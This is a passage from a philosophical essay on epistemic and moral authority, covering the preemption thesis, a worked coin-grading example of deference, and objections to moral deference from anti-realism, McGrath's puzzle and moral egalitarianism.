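|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66 | 63 | about 95% | 90% |
| They disagree | 34 | 27 | about 79% | 90% |

If Daniel replaces his own opinion with Ruth's verdict, he has only her general record to go on, so he will be 90% confident every time. If he counts his own opinion too, he will be more confident when they agree and less confident, at 79%, when they disagree. Since 79% is still well above half, he accepts her verdict on every coin under both policies and gets 90 right answers. An argument based only on the number of right answers therefore cannot favour either policy.

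The policies differ in how well Daniel's confidence fits the facts. Under preemption, he is 90% confident in Ruth's judgment of each disputed coin, so he expects her to be right about roughly 31 of the 34. She is right about 27. Suppose someone offers to pay him £1 for each disputed coin that turns out as Ruth says, and he must pay £5 for each one that doesn't. At 90% confidence this looks like a good bet, but he would win £27 and lose £35. On the total-evidence view, he should refuse, so that view gives the better account of how confident he should be.

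Daniel's confidence is also wrong when he and Ruth agree, because 90% is then too low. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger finds preemption especially problematic in cases of agreement. He reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy that makes the point in terms of probability. If Eleanor has her own reason for thinking that eating meat is wrong, that reason and her friend's belief together make the conclusion more probable than her friend's belief does alone. Dormandy requires only that the two reasons are consistent and logically independent, and that neither makes the other less probable.

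Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, proposes a simple weighted average. Maria is 80% confident of something, he would put it at 90%, and he thinks her opinion should count twice as much as his. He therefore averages 80, 80 and 90 and arrives at about 83%. The method extends easily to several authorities of different quality, but it can't be right for Ruth and Daniel. When they agree, her verdict deserves 95% confidence, which is higher than any average of 90 and 70. Averaging suits people who have looked at the same evidence, as Dougherty and Maria have, better than people whose errors are independent.

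Raz's argument also assumes that Daniel can't tell which disagreements he is likely to be right about. Suppose that Roman coins are his hobby and that 20 of the 100 coins are Roman. He gets 19 of these right and 51 of the other 80, while Ruth is right about 90% of each kind. If Daniel trusts himself on Roman coins and Ruth on the rest, he will be right about 91 coins, slightly more than Ruth. Zagzebski can accept this, because on the truth justification Ruth was never an authority for him on Roman coins. But then Daniel has to know for which coins Ruth is an authority before he sets his own judgment aside.

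### Withholding belief

Keren accepts preemption but thinks Raz's argument fails to establish it for beliefs. The man deciding whether to sell his shares has only two options, because putting off the decision has the same result as deciding not to sell. Someone considering a claim can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment, and suspending judgment guarantees that he avoids a false belief.

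If Daniel suspends judgment whenever he and Ruth disagree, he ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones. If he always follows her, he ends up with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. Which policy is better depends on how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is. If they matter equally, following Ruth is clearly better. If a false belief is five times as bad, following her scores 90 minus 50, or 40, while suspending judgment on the disputed coins scores 63 minus 15, or 48. Following her adds 27 true beliefs and 7 false ones, so suspending judgment is better once a false belief is more than about 3.9 times (27 divided by 7) as bad as a true one is good.

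Daniel's confidence can therefore affect what he believes as well as what he bets. If he is 90% confident about every coin, he will accept Ruth's verdicts until a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good. Above that ratio, he will suspend judgment about every coin, including those on which he and Ruth agree, even though believing her about those is worthwhile until the ratio reaches 21.

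Zagzebski replies that the authority has three options too. Ruth can say that the evidence about a coin is inconclusive, and Daniel will do best to believe or withhold as she says. Zagzebski adds, following William James, that a person who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold more often. This reply works for coins that Ruth herself can see are doubtful. But Daniel's disagreement is a further sign that something may be wrong, and Ruth may not know about it when she gives her verdict. Even if she is right about 90% of the coins she is willing to judge, the disputed ones are still less certain than the others. Her willingness to withhold would fully answer Keren's point only if she first heard Daniel's view and took it into account.

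### Limited preemption

In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a version of preemption. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains good reason to think that the authority has evaluated her own evidence better than she has. If Daniel learns what Ruth believes about a coin, and she has noticed everything he noticed and judged it more skilfully, he should no longer rely on his observations directly. Preemptionists often add that if he relied on both her belief and his observations, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

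The term "undercutting" comes from the general theory of how new information can undermine a belief. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives an example in which Fred sees some widgets that look red and believes that they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but their look is no guide to their colour, so Fred should stop using it. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's belief does the same to a layperson's assessment of the evidence.

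The coin example can be changed to fit their account. So far Daniel's opinion has added information because his errors were independent of Ruth's. Suppose instead that he learned the trade from her and picked up many of her blind spots. He agrees with her on three quarters of the coins she gets right and three quarters of those she gets wrong. He still judges 70 coins in 100 correctly. But now Ruth is right 90% of the time whether or not he agrees with her, so his opinion adds nothing to hers, and preemption gives the right confidence.

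Dormandy's conditions, at least as Jäger reports them, are therefore not quite enough. Daniel's and Ruth's judgments are logically independent, and each makes the other more likely, yet together they support the conclusion no better than Ruth's does alone. Jäger answers the charge of double counting by saying that an authority's believing something partly because of my reason is a different fact from the reason itself, and he doesn't see why the two can't be added together. They are different facts, but the case of Daniel and Ruth shows that a second fact doesn't always add support.

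It is unclear how often an authority has considered everything a layperson has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane without answering. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered and rejected his reasons for the higher route or had never thought of them.

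Constantin and Grundmann also limit the questions that preemption covers. They say that if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees nothing in a clear sky, the question no longer falls within the astronomer's domain of authority, because the layperson's method of answering it is as good as hers. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, and he finds it absurd that confirming her prediction should discredit her. This seems less absurd if she is merely no longer needed on that question. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue that even limited preemption is false on reasonable assumptions about reliability. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* faults some qualified versions because they cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing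 with an authority.

### Whether people can set their reasons aside

Some critics doubt that anyone can let an authority's word replace their own reasons in the way the preemption thesis requires. Zagzebski says that replacing one's reasons does not mean ignoring them, but Dougherty finds this mysterious. If Eleanor has the pigs clearly in mind and thinks they are a reason to believe that eating meat is wrong, he does not see how they could have no effect on what she believes. He also denies that an authority's word is too different from other reasons to combine with them. If he sees grocery bags on the floor and Jill tells him that Jim has been to the market, he is right to be more confident that Jim went than if he had only the bags or only her word to go on.

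On Raz's account of authority over action, as McMyler (2014) explains it in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, people subject to a directive may think about the opposing reasons as much as they like, provided that they do not act on them. A soldier can believe that an order is foolish and still carry it out. McMyler doubts that anything similar is possible for belief. A reason for belief bears on whether a claim is true, whereas a reason not to rely on some other reason seems to bear on a different question.

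Grundmann's widget example partly answers both critics. Fred still sees the widgets as red and knows that things which look red usually are, but he gives this no weight. The red light isn't direct evidence of the widgets' colour, yet it clearly affects what he should believe about it. So people can be aware of a reason without relying on it, at least when they know what is wrong with it. Eleanor's task is harder because she has learned only that her friend is a better judge, not that her own memory of the pigs is faulty. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs closer study and points out that if preemption is both essential to obeying authority and impossible, nobody can obey an authority.

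Dougherty allows that a person might discard her own reasoning if she became certain that she had no idea what she was doing. He also describes someone who learns, before considering a question, that another person is so far ahead of her that thinking about it would waste her time. She has no reasons to set aside, because she never collected any, and her decision not to collect them is a practical one. Dougherty suspects that cases like this make preemption look plausible. Eleanor comes close to this in Hills's original story, since she asked her friend instead of working through the question.

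Keren offers another defense of preemption, based on what trust involves. If you install cameras around the house in case the babysitter misbehaves, you do not trust the babysitter. Similarly, someone who weighs all her own evidence in case the speaker is wrong does not trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so a person can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. He adds that Keren has described what full trust is like without showing when it is rational. Zagzebski accepts that degrees matter when authorities compete, but says that she invests herself in some authorities, and would not call herself 70% sure of one religion and 68% sure of another. Her reply may fairly describe commitment to a church, but it leaves open how confident Eleanor should be that her friend is right about meat.

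### Wild claims and bad authorities

Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She thinks the patient should stop treating this doctor as an authority. Jennifer Lackey objects that if preemption is right, the patient can't do so rationally, because the doctor's judgment has replaced all the reasons he could have used to reject it. Grundmann lists similar cases, including one of Lackey's in which your trusted pastor tells you that women are morally inferior to men.

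This case is not a problem for the total-evidence view. Suppose a parishioner has excellent grounds for being 99.9% sure that the pastor's claim is false, and the pastor is right 90% of the time. After hearing him, she should still be about 99% sure that it is false, and she should think less of his judgment.

Grundmann replies that an authority's word replaces only the layperson's reasons within the authority's domain, so the layperson may still use reasons from outside it. Jäger mentions three kinds that Grundmann has in mind: that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that her claim has false implications for some other subject. The patient, for instance, can work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.

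Grundmann also denies that a claim's seeming outrageous is in itself a reason to reject it. In his example, a rope tied tightly around the equator is lengthened by 12 metres. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap averages 1.9 metres. Moral claims can surprise people in the same way. Many people once found it outrageous that women should vote, and they would have done well to listen to someone wiser.

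But the restriction to outside reasons works less well for the parishioner than for the patient. She can notice that other clergy disagree with the pastor or that he contradicts himself. Her best reason for rejecting his claim, though, is that she has known many women and men and has not found the women any worse. That is a judgment of moral character, so it falls within the pastor's supposed domain and she would have to set it aside. If every other authority she recognises agrees with him and his views are consistent, she may have no permitted reason to reject his claim.

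Lackey makes a broader objection of this kind about people whose communities have taught them to admire terrorists or white supremacists. Jäger answers that such leaders are not in fact better placed to judge, so they are not authorities on any account that requires actual superiority. He acknowledges that this does not help people who choose the wrong authorities. Nor does it help Zagzebski much, since her first-person theses rely on what a person conscientiously judges. Grundmann takes up the problem again in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), which defends the authority of experts but leaves it open to scrutiny by laypeople.

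### What is left for moral belief

No laboratory test will show whether Eleanor's friend was right about meat, and figures like Ruth's 90% are rarely available for anyone's moral judgment. So Eleanor can't calculate that her friend's view deserves 79% confidence rather than 90%. But some of the argument doesn't depend on exact figures. If Eleanor has good reason to think that her friend judges such questions well, and much better than she does, she shouldn't overrule her friend merely because the opposing view is her own. She can believe that eating meat is wrong mainly because her friend believes it, while the contented animals on her uncle's farm leave her a little less sure. This is still deference, and the truth justification can support it, but it falls short of preemption.

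How much weight Eleanor's own reasons deserve depends partly on whether she and her friend tend to make the same mistakes. People who grew up in the same town, eating the same food, may well share moral blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The weight also depends on whether her friend has already considered those reasons, which Eleanor can find out by asking. If the friend has visited farms like the uncle's, thought hard about contented animals, and still believes that eating them is wrong, Eleanor has grounds for giving their contentment little separate weight, even if she can't follow all of her friend's reasoning. Limited preemption is most plausible in this case, and it applies only to that one reason, not to everything Eleanor thinks about meat.

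Eleanor can suspend judgment about meat, but she still has to eat something for dinner, just as the man with the shares must either sell or keep them. Keren points out that Raz's argument about the shares works only on some assumption about how bad each mistake would be, such as that wrongly selling and wrongly keeping are equally bad. Eleanor's possible mistakes are not equally bad, because if she gives up lamb needlessly, she loses some pleasant meals, whereas if she eats it wrongly, animals have suffered and died for those meals. Suppose that her friend had said eating meat was fine while Eleanor thought it wrong, and that the two of them were as reliable as Ruth and Daniel. Eleanor should then think it about 79% likely that her friend was right. But she should still not eat the lamb if eating it wrongly would be more than about 3.9 times as bad as giving it up needlessly.

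## The objection that there are no moral truths

So far Eleanor has assumed that her friend could be right about meat. Some philosophers think there are no moral truths, so nobody can be right about such a question. The truth justification requires Eleanor to judge that her friend is more likely than she is to reach the truth. But if no moral claim is true, her friend can't be more likely than she is to believe a true one, and neither her friend nor anyone else is a moral authority.

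The truth justification depends on what Eleanor conscientiously judges, so if she has never doubted that there are moral truths, she can satisfy it even if there are none. She would then be reasonable but mistaken, as she would be if her friend had fooled her with a serious manner. The objection therefore undermines her justification only once she starts to believe that there are no moral truths.

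Suppose Eleanor thinks there is a 30% chance that there are no moral truths, and that if there are some, her friend gets them right 90% of the time and she gets them right 70% of the time. Her friend's verdict then has a 63% chance of being true, and the verdict she would reach alone has a 49% chance. Her doubt lowers both figures in the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own judgment, though it does give her a reason to be less sure of her friend's. If her doubt rose to 50%, her friend's verdict would have only a 45% chance of being true. Eleanor should then leave the question open under Keren's amendment, which requires an authority to be good at judging the question as well as better at it than she is.

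### Which views leave room for a better judge

Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments are beliefs that represent the world as being a certain way, that some of these beliefs are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A philosopher can reject realism by denying any of these three claims, and the consequences for Eleanor's friend vary a good deal depending on which one.

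Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, accept that moral judgments are beliefs but deny that any are true. They think "eating meat is wrong", like "my neighbour is a witch", attributes a property that nothing has. If they are right, Eleanor's friend can't be better than she is at finding moral truths. The friend might be better at avoiding moral falsehoods, but only by having fewer moral beliefs, so the closest thing to a moral authority would be an error theorist.

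If an error theorist tells Eleanor that she ought to check whether there are any moral facts before trusting anyone about them, he relies on a fact about what a careful inquirer ought to do. Hyun argues that the four strongest arguments against moral facts have equally plausible counterparts against facts of this kind. Bart Streumer accepts an error theory about both kinds of fact, but thinks that nobody can believe it. An error theorist who rejects only moral facts could reply that facts about what an inquirer ought to do are just facts about which methods lead to the truth, and that he doesn't deny those.

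Emotivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs that describe anything. A. J. Ayer held that someone who calls truthfulness a duty expresses a feeling about truthfulness, and a feeling is neither true nor false. The friend's feelings about meat may be calmer or better informed than Eleanor's, but they can't be more accurate. Later expressivists also think that moral judgments resemble desires more than descriptions, but many of them want to keep ordinary talk of moral truth. Simon Blackburn uses a minimal notion of truth, on which judging it true that stealing is wrong is just judging that stealing is wrong. Allan Gibbard even allows something like deference. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, quote his view that in the right conditions, if another person finds a norm independently credible, that must count in favour of my accepting it. So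 an expressivist can say that Eleanor's friend is likelier to be right about meat. But the expressivist may mean little more than that he approves of how the friend responds to such questions, and a realist will find that claim too weak.

On other views, there are moral truths, but they depend on attitudes. According to simple subjectivism, when Eleanor calls eating meat wrong, she states that she disapproves of it. She is usually the best judge of that, though a friend may notice her disapproval before she does. If a whole culture's attitudes determine what is wrong, moral experts are easy to find, since someone who has lived in the culture for a long time will know its attitudes better than a child or a newcomer. But then, if enough of their neighbours approved of slavery, a minister who told a slaveholder in 1840 that it was wrong was mistaken, and the neighbours would have been a more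 reliable source.

Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever results from a properly specified course of deliberation. On some versions, the deliberation starts from each person's own practical commitments, so the truth may differ for Eleanor and her friend. Christine Korsgaard argues instead that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, to act only on principles that everyone could act on), so the answers are the same for everyone. David Velleman thinks that all agents aim to understand themselves, and that this gives them a small core of shared moral themes. On each of these views, people can deliberate well or badly. So, just as an accountant can tell me what my own receipts add up to, a clear-headed friend who knows Eleanor's commitments may see what follows from them before she does.

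Only error theorists and emotivists of Ayer's kind therefore accept the premise that there are no moral truths. The other views change the account of what a moral authority is good at, and some imply that such authorities are rare, but none implies that they are impossible.

### Whether authority could do without truth

Zagzebski takes up scepticism about moral truth in chapter 8 of her book. In her summary of the chapter, she says that epistemic egoism about morality is incoherent, though it is probably the dominant view. This charge fits many people who object to moral deference on the grounds that there are no moral truths. A man may say this and still condemn his brother-in-law for cheating on his taxes. He trusts his own moral judgment to get something right, but if there is nothing to get right, he should stop trusting his own judgment as well as other people's. The objection can therefore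 trouble Zagzebski only when it comes from someone who accepts what it implies about his own moral beliefs.

The reflection justification suggests a further reply to that person, although the reply is a reconstruction from Zagzebski's theory, not one she makes herself. This justification refers only to survival under reflection, not to truth. People who think that no moral claim is true still have moral convictions, some of which last for decades while others are abandoned as soon as they are questioned. Since Zagzebski already treats survival as the only test of truth, a sceptic could use the same test without taking it to show that a conviction is true. If the friend's convictions have survived reflection better than Eleanor's, Eleanor has a reason to adopt them.

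An error theorist can't make much use of this. If he thinks nothing is wrong, the belief that eating meat is wrong won't survive his reflection for long. Conscientious reflection aims at the truth, and he thinks there is no truth to reach about whether eating meat is wrong, so he can reflect conscientiously on the question only by reminding himself of that.

The reply suits an expressivist better. Zagzebski says that a reflective person aims for mental states that fit their objects, including fitting emotions as well as true beliefs. An expressivist might treat moral convictions as attitudes like these and try to acquire ones that she won't later disown. The friend would then resemble someone who can tell which career you will tire of, and it is sensible to consult a friend like that. But the slaveholder could say that his approval of slavery passes the same test, and without moral truth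 it is hard to explain what he has got wrong. *Epistemic Authority and Autonomy of the Epistemic Subject* already considers it a serious defect in Zagzebski's theory that she fails to show an essential link between following an authority and reaching the truth. A version that gave up moral truth could not supply that link.

### From unease about deference to doubts about moral truth

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, develops an argument in the other direction, starting from the fact that moral deference seems odd. In an example from Davia and Palmira, John regards Stephanie as a moral expert and believes on her word alone that eating meat is permissible. His belief seems as suspicious as Eleanor's. Yet if there are moral facts that are not obvious and don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people should be better than others at discovering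 them, as some people are better at geography, and asking those people should seem ordinary. Because it doesn't, we have a reason to doubt that there are such facts.

McGrath calls this a puzzle and claims no definitive solution, though she endorses one response as the most promising. Hyun notices that the same unease weakens a common argument for realism. David Brink argued that only realism fits how people deliberate about moral questions, argue as if there were right answers, and admit they may be mistaken. But refusing to let others do one's moral thinking is also part of that practice, and realism doesn't obviously fit it.

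All this matters only if denying moral truth would explain the unease, and Hyun argues that the main attempts to explain it this way fail. The first is that people dislike moral deference because they sense that moral judgments can't be true, which would make deferring pointless. But hardly anyone is troubled when a drunk man who has made an insensitive joke asks the designated driver whether he ought to apologise, or when a four-year-old believes her father that stealing her sister's toy was wrong, though deferring would be just as pointless in these cases.

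According to a subjectivist explanation, Eleanor's question is odd because she is asking somebody else about her own state of mind. Hyun replies with a case in which you overhear Jake say that eating meat is wrong and, not wanting to think it through, ask Jill whether what he said is true. If subjectivism is right, you are asking Jill about Jake's state of mind, which is a normal thing to do, but the question seems as odd as Eleanor's. McGrath also suggests that constructivists can explain the unease, because someone who defers treats morality as a stock of facts that existed before anyone deliberated. Hyun replies with a man who asks his wife whether a brown jacket would be unfashionable at a dinner party, and another who asks a friend whether it is impolite to open a work email with the recipient's first name. Both simply accept the answer, and such deference bothers nobody, even though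 human minds made the rules of fashion and etiquette.

Hyun's cases work best against the simplest versions of these views. A subjectivist could say that wrongness depends on what a person would disapprove of when sober, in which case the designated driver might be a good guide. Davia and Palmira argue that Korsgaard's constructivism, and Velleman's within its shared core, faces McGrath's puzzle just as realism does, because on these views the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask.

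Julia Driver compares moral deference with deference about art. As Blanchard (2018) restates the comparison in *Moral realism and reliance on moral testimony*, if moral norms are objective, deferring about morality should be at least as acceptable as deferring about beauty, which is less objective. But it seems less acceptable. Someone might readily take a critic's word that a painting is a masterpiece but not her word about euthanasia. Driver raises this challenge to answer it. Not everyone shares the intuition behind it, and it does seem odd to call a symphony sublime without having heard it.

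If Driver's contrast is right, however, it also weakens the argument from unease, because deference then seems less odd in the less objective subject. The jacket and email examples suggest the same thing. Since the oddness of deference does not reliably accompany a lack of objective facts, it is poor evidence that morality lacks them. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, even explains the unease by a commitment to moral truth. She thinks people want one another to keep using their own moral judgment because a group in which everyone does so is more likely to find the truth than one in which deference is widespread, although an individual may sometimes do better by deferring.

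### Whether the unease is moral or epistemic

Blanchard thinks that McGrath's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "inappropriate". Constant surveillance is an appropriate way to learn what somebody does all day, in the sense that it works, but it is normally a wrongful invasion of privacy. Realism predicts only that deference is epistemically appropriate, that is, a good way to reach true and justified moral beliefs. If John's deference to Stephanie is morally inappropriate, that does not make realism's prediction false.

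Blanchard therefore needs to show that the unease is moral. He imagines Eleazar, an Orthodox Jew, who asks his reliable friend Esther whether two foods have the same status under Jewish dietary law and believes her when she says both are kosher. Eleazar also believes on her word that men and women have equal moral status. People who object to his taking her word on the second question tend to think that something is wrong with him or his conduct. When someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock, these people deny that he knows the time but don't think worse of him. Blanchard adds that the leading explanations of what is wrong with moral deference, such as the loss of autonomy or authenticity, concern how a person ought to live.

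Fileva also finds the moral reading more plausible, and gives the example of a manuscript reviewer who knows that the second reviewer is a better judge than she is. The first reviewer would probably be right more often if she simply adopted his verdict, but doing so would generally still be inappropriate.

The question about men and women is not the best test, because its answer ought to be obvious, as Blanchard recognises. Having to ask it reflects badly on Eleazar whatever he does next. Eleanor's question about meat is harder. People who are uneasy about her sometimes ask how she can tell that her friend is any good at such questions, which is an epistemic complaint. But a realist can share it without giving up moral facts, because it is about recognising a reliable judge. So Blanchard's reply seems mostly right. It also fits Zagzebski's view, because it leaves Eleanor's belief justified.

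Davia and Palmira instead answer the puzzle by saying that John's deference is suspicious because Stephanie is his equal, and deferring completely to an equal would be suspicious on any subject. McGrath restricts her puzzle to pure moral deference between people who are thinking equally clearly. Davia and Palmira argue that, under this restriction, John and Stephanie are epistemic peers as Thomas Kelly defines them, meaning people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Even the philosophers who give most weight to a peer's disagreement recommend only that John move towards Stephanie's view or suspend judgment, rather than replace his view with hers.

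A defender of the puzzle who argues that there are no moral facts can't also say that Stephanie has extra, purely moral evidence, because there would be no moral facts for that evidence to be about. Realists who believe in irreducible moral facts can say she has such evidence, so Davia and Palmira's solution works less well for them. To use it, they have to add a disputed claim about how people know moral facts, for instance that anyone who is equal to Stephanie in the other respects has equal access to those facts.

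The main weakness of this solution is that Kelly's general virtues don't include skill at a particular kind of question. Even if Ruth and Daniel were equally intelligent, careful and unbiased, and looked at the same coin in the same light, Ruth would judge it better. If moral judgment is partly a skill like hers, John and Stephanie may be far from equal. The solution also seems not to cover Eleanor's case, since she asks her friend without having worked through the question. Davia and Palmira say that if John has no familiarity with the evidence, then Stephanie, being his peer, has none either, and he would be foolish to rely on her. But Eleanor's friend has thought about meat. Even if Eleanor knew every fact about farms that her friend knows, they would not be peers, because her friend would be familiar with arguments that Eleanor isn't. Many readers would still feel uneasy about Eleanor.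 Davia and Palmira also don't deny that there are moral experts elsewhere, so their solution gives no reason to think that Zagzebski's authorities don't exist.

### Historical accident and the wisest people who ever lived

Someone who rejects McGrath's argument can still wonder why a wise person's moral convictions should have anything to do with the truth. Cottingham (2014), in *Authority and Trust*, agrees with Zagzebski that epistemic self-reliance is untenable, but his worry about historical accident also applies to the authorities she puts in its place. By "radical contingency" in ethics, Bernard Williams meant that our moral ideas might have been different, and that the changes that produced them do not obviously vindicate them against their rivals. If I turn to a wiser person for help, that person's convictions may just be products of the same accidents as mine.

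Cottingham thinks basic logic is safer than moral convictions, because nobody can coherently mistrust it. He thinks the reflection justification doesn't help, since the culture that produced a belief is also likely to influence the later reflection that tests it. In his religious parallel, a devout Catholic from Dublin might have judged just as sincerely, had he grown up in Baghdad, that Islamic teaching would best survive his reflection. Cottingham concludes that Zagzebski's theory is incomplete without an account of what moral truth is and why reflective moral beliefs tend to track it. Descartes had such an account. He thought God gave people a natural light of reason, which reveals goodness as clearly as it reveals that two and three make five.

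Zagzebski's reply doesn't offer an account of moral truth. Her appeal to figures such as Socrates and the Buddha assumes that rational people can recognise wisdom even from another historical period. She says her position would be stronger if she could rely on divine providence, but she chose not to do so because of her book's audience. People are fallible, she says, but they can do no better than to trust the wisest among them and their own ability to recognise who the wisest are.

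This recognition is stronger evidence when people arrive at it independently. Daniel's agreement with Ruth added nothing when he had picked up her blind spots. Similarly, Europeans who admire Socrates learned what wisdom looks like partly from Plato's portrait of him, so their admiration is weak evidence that he was wise. It would be better evidence if people in Greece and northern India came to admire similar qualities without much contact. But it would still be evidence about general qualities such as self-command, and a person can have those and be wrong about a particular question. The traditions that Zagzebski relies on to protect the insights of the wise can also protect mistakes. Christian and Buddhist societies, for example, honoured the founders of their religions and kept slaves for centuries.

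Zagzebski could also question whether she needs an account of moral truth at all, since people trusted their eyes long before they had a theory of light. But they had no reports of people with equally good eyes looking at the same hill and seeing a lake. Similar disagreements do occur over moral questions, and Zagzebski needs some reason to think that one side is mistaken and not just shaped by a different history. The appeal to recognisable wisdom assumes, without showing, that there is something for the wise to be right about, so Cottingham's challenge stands on this point.

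Cottingham suggests that we stop theorising and act. A person who joins a tradition and takes part in its way of life may come to see from the inside that her trust was justified. He admits that this involves risk. But the woman whom the elders raised to obey her brothers has already spent a lifetime inside a tradition, and her trust seems justified to her too.

But historical accident gives Eleanor no reason to prefer her own judgment. Her view of meat came from her uncle's farm and her parents' table, so it is as much an accident of history as her friend's. If that makes her doubt both views, she might learn more by asking someone who grew up where nobody eats meat.

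## The objection that no one is a moral superior

Someone can accept that there is a moral truth about eating meat and still deny that Eleanor's friend is better placed than Eleanor to find it. If all people are equals in moral matters, Eleanor has no grounds for judging that her friend is better placed, as the truth justification requires. Philosophers call the belief in this equality moral egalitarianism, but the name covers several claims. It may mean that people are equal in their capacity for moral judgment, in their access to the relevant evidence, in their standing to be respected, or in their right not to be ruled by other people's values.

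### Four kinds of equality

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, traces the belief in equal moral capacity to the Protestant Reformation and its idea that no human gatekeepers control the way to salvation. He argues that even if every normal adult can in principle work out what morality requires, some will have learned more than others, if only because they have lived longer. There would therefore still be plenty of people to defer to. Nearly everyone agrees that children should defer to their parents about right and wrong. Someone who thinks that no adult has anything to learn from another must explain why the gap in moral knowledge between parents and children closes once the children grow up. Either people stop learning about morality early in adult life, or the gap disappears as soon as children come of age. Sreenivasan finds neither plausible.

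He also doubts that people have equal access to moral truth. If moral truths don't depend on us, it would be a giant coincidence if even the least able normal adult had access to all of them. A constructivist can explain this access by saying that morality is made to suit human capacities, but Sreenivasan thinks this gives up morality's objectivity. Even if access is equal, people can make unequal use of it, as Ruth and Daniel do when they look at the same coin. Equal access makes deference pointless only when the question is also easy, as when two people look out of the same window to see whether it is raining. Some moral questions are that easy, such as whether it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun.

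Equal standing to be respected concerns how people should treat one another. A surgeon owes her patient courtesy and honesty, and she can give him both without supposing that his opinion about where to cut is as good as hers. Similarly, Eleanor's friend may be right about meat and still be wrong to sneer at Eleanor's uncle. Respect might require the friend to hear him out, but not to think him as likely to be right as she is.

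Because people have an equal right not to be ruled by others' values, Eleanor's friend may not throw away Eleanor's lamb. This right doesn't count against Zagzebski's authorities, who have no power to give orders, but it matters when moral advice comes with power. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert give the example of review boards, which must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Someone could think that a board's members judge research ethics very well and still object to their having a veto.

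None of these four claims rules out moral authorities. There would be none if people were in fact equally reliable on every moral question, but equal capacity and equal access would make them so only if everyone had used both equally well. Sreenivasan thinks most people know somebody who is better than they are in at least some area of morality, and that it takes only a little honesty to admit it.

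### Zagzebski's answer

In chapter 8 of her book, Zagzebski discusses moral egalitarianism as a possible reason for rejecting moral authority. As Alex and colleagues summarise the chapter, she sees no reason to deny that there are moral exemplars, people whom others admire on reflection as outstandingly good or wise. Yet in a passage that Coady (2014) quotes in *Communal and Institutional Trust*, she also holds that a conscientious person has "the same basic trust" in the faculties of everyone she finds to be generally like herself. Zagzebski also recommends seeing others as basically equal to ourselves, because this curbs the tendency to inflate the self. Her acceptance of moral superiors may seem odd given how much equality she starts from.

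The two positions are consistent because equal trust is only a starting point. A woman who joins a jury of strangers has no reason to trust any one of them more than the others. By the third day she may have noticed that a retired nurse keeps catching things the rest miss. She can then give the nurse's opinion more weight without having been wrong to trust everyone equally at first.

If equality is the default, Eleanor needs as much evidence to rank herself above her friend as to rank her friend above herself. Egalitarians who insist on thinking for themselves tend to forget this. If everyone is equally reliable, a person's own opinion is one among a great many. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) considers an argument from McGrath (2008), which he takes to imply that people should regard everyone else as their equal on controversial moral questions. He combines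 this with the view that an equal's opinion deserves about as much weight as one's own. Sherman is inclined to think that cloning human beings is not inherently wrong, but a Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans disagree. On these two views, he would have to become highly confident that cloning is wrong. The argument also gives him no reason to count only Americans, or only the living. The philosopher David Killoren has suggested that most of the people in history whose judgment we would have to respect found slavery acceptable.

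Suppose that nine people each judge coins as well as Daniel does, correctly 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, as often as Ruth. Daniel would therefore do much better to believe the majority than to rely on himself, even though none of the nine is superior to him. People who grew up together share some of their errors, so a real community would do less well. Still, if everyone were equally reliable, Eleanor would have reason to defer to a crowd instead of a friend.

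### Peter and the women who notice

Authority doesn't require general superiority either. In Karen Jones's "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Peter, the man who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, belongs to a cooperative household that is looking for a new member. The women in the house turn down applicants they find sexist, and Peter often can't see what they object to. Jones argues that he should trust the women rather than conclude that they are oversensitive, because he knows that they have far more experience of sexism than he has and that he has missed it before.

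This doesn't make the women better people than Peter, or better judges of every moral question. He may be the one who notices when the household is unfair to its poorest member, and then they should listen to him. Zagzebski's theses allow for this, since they concern only whether I would do better by believing a particular person on a particular matter. Sreenivasan's main example is also limited to one virtue. A man whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him that paying would be excessive, and that he can offer the cousin a friend's couch or his own floor. He believes her because she is reliable about generosity, though she might be a poor judge of when to keep a secret.

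Peter's case supports the view that people differ in moral competence, but a critic could say that the women have more non-moral information. They may know from experience how men who make certain remarks go on to behave. If so, Peter's deference is partly impure. It seems unlikely to be wholly impure, because Peter could hear the same remark, learn how such men behave, and still fail to see that the remark was demeaning. Peter also has better grounds for deferring than Eleanor does, because he now recognises particular mistakes he has made and knows why the women would be better at this than he is. Eleanor needs comparable grounds for deferring to her friend.

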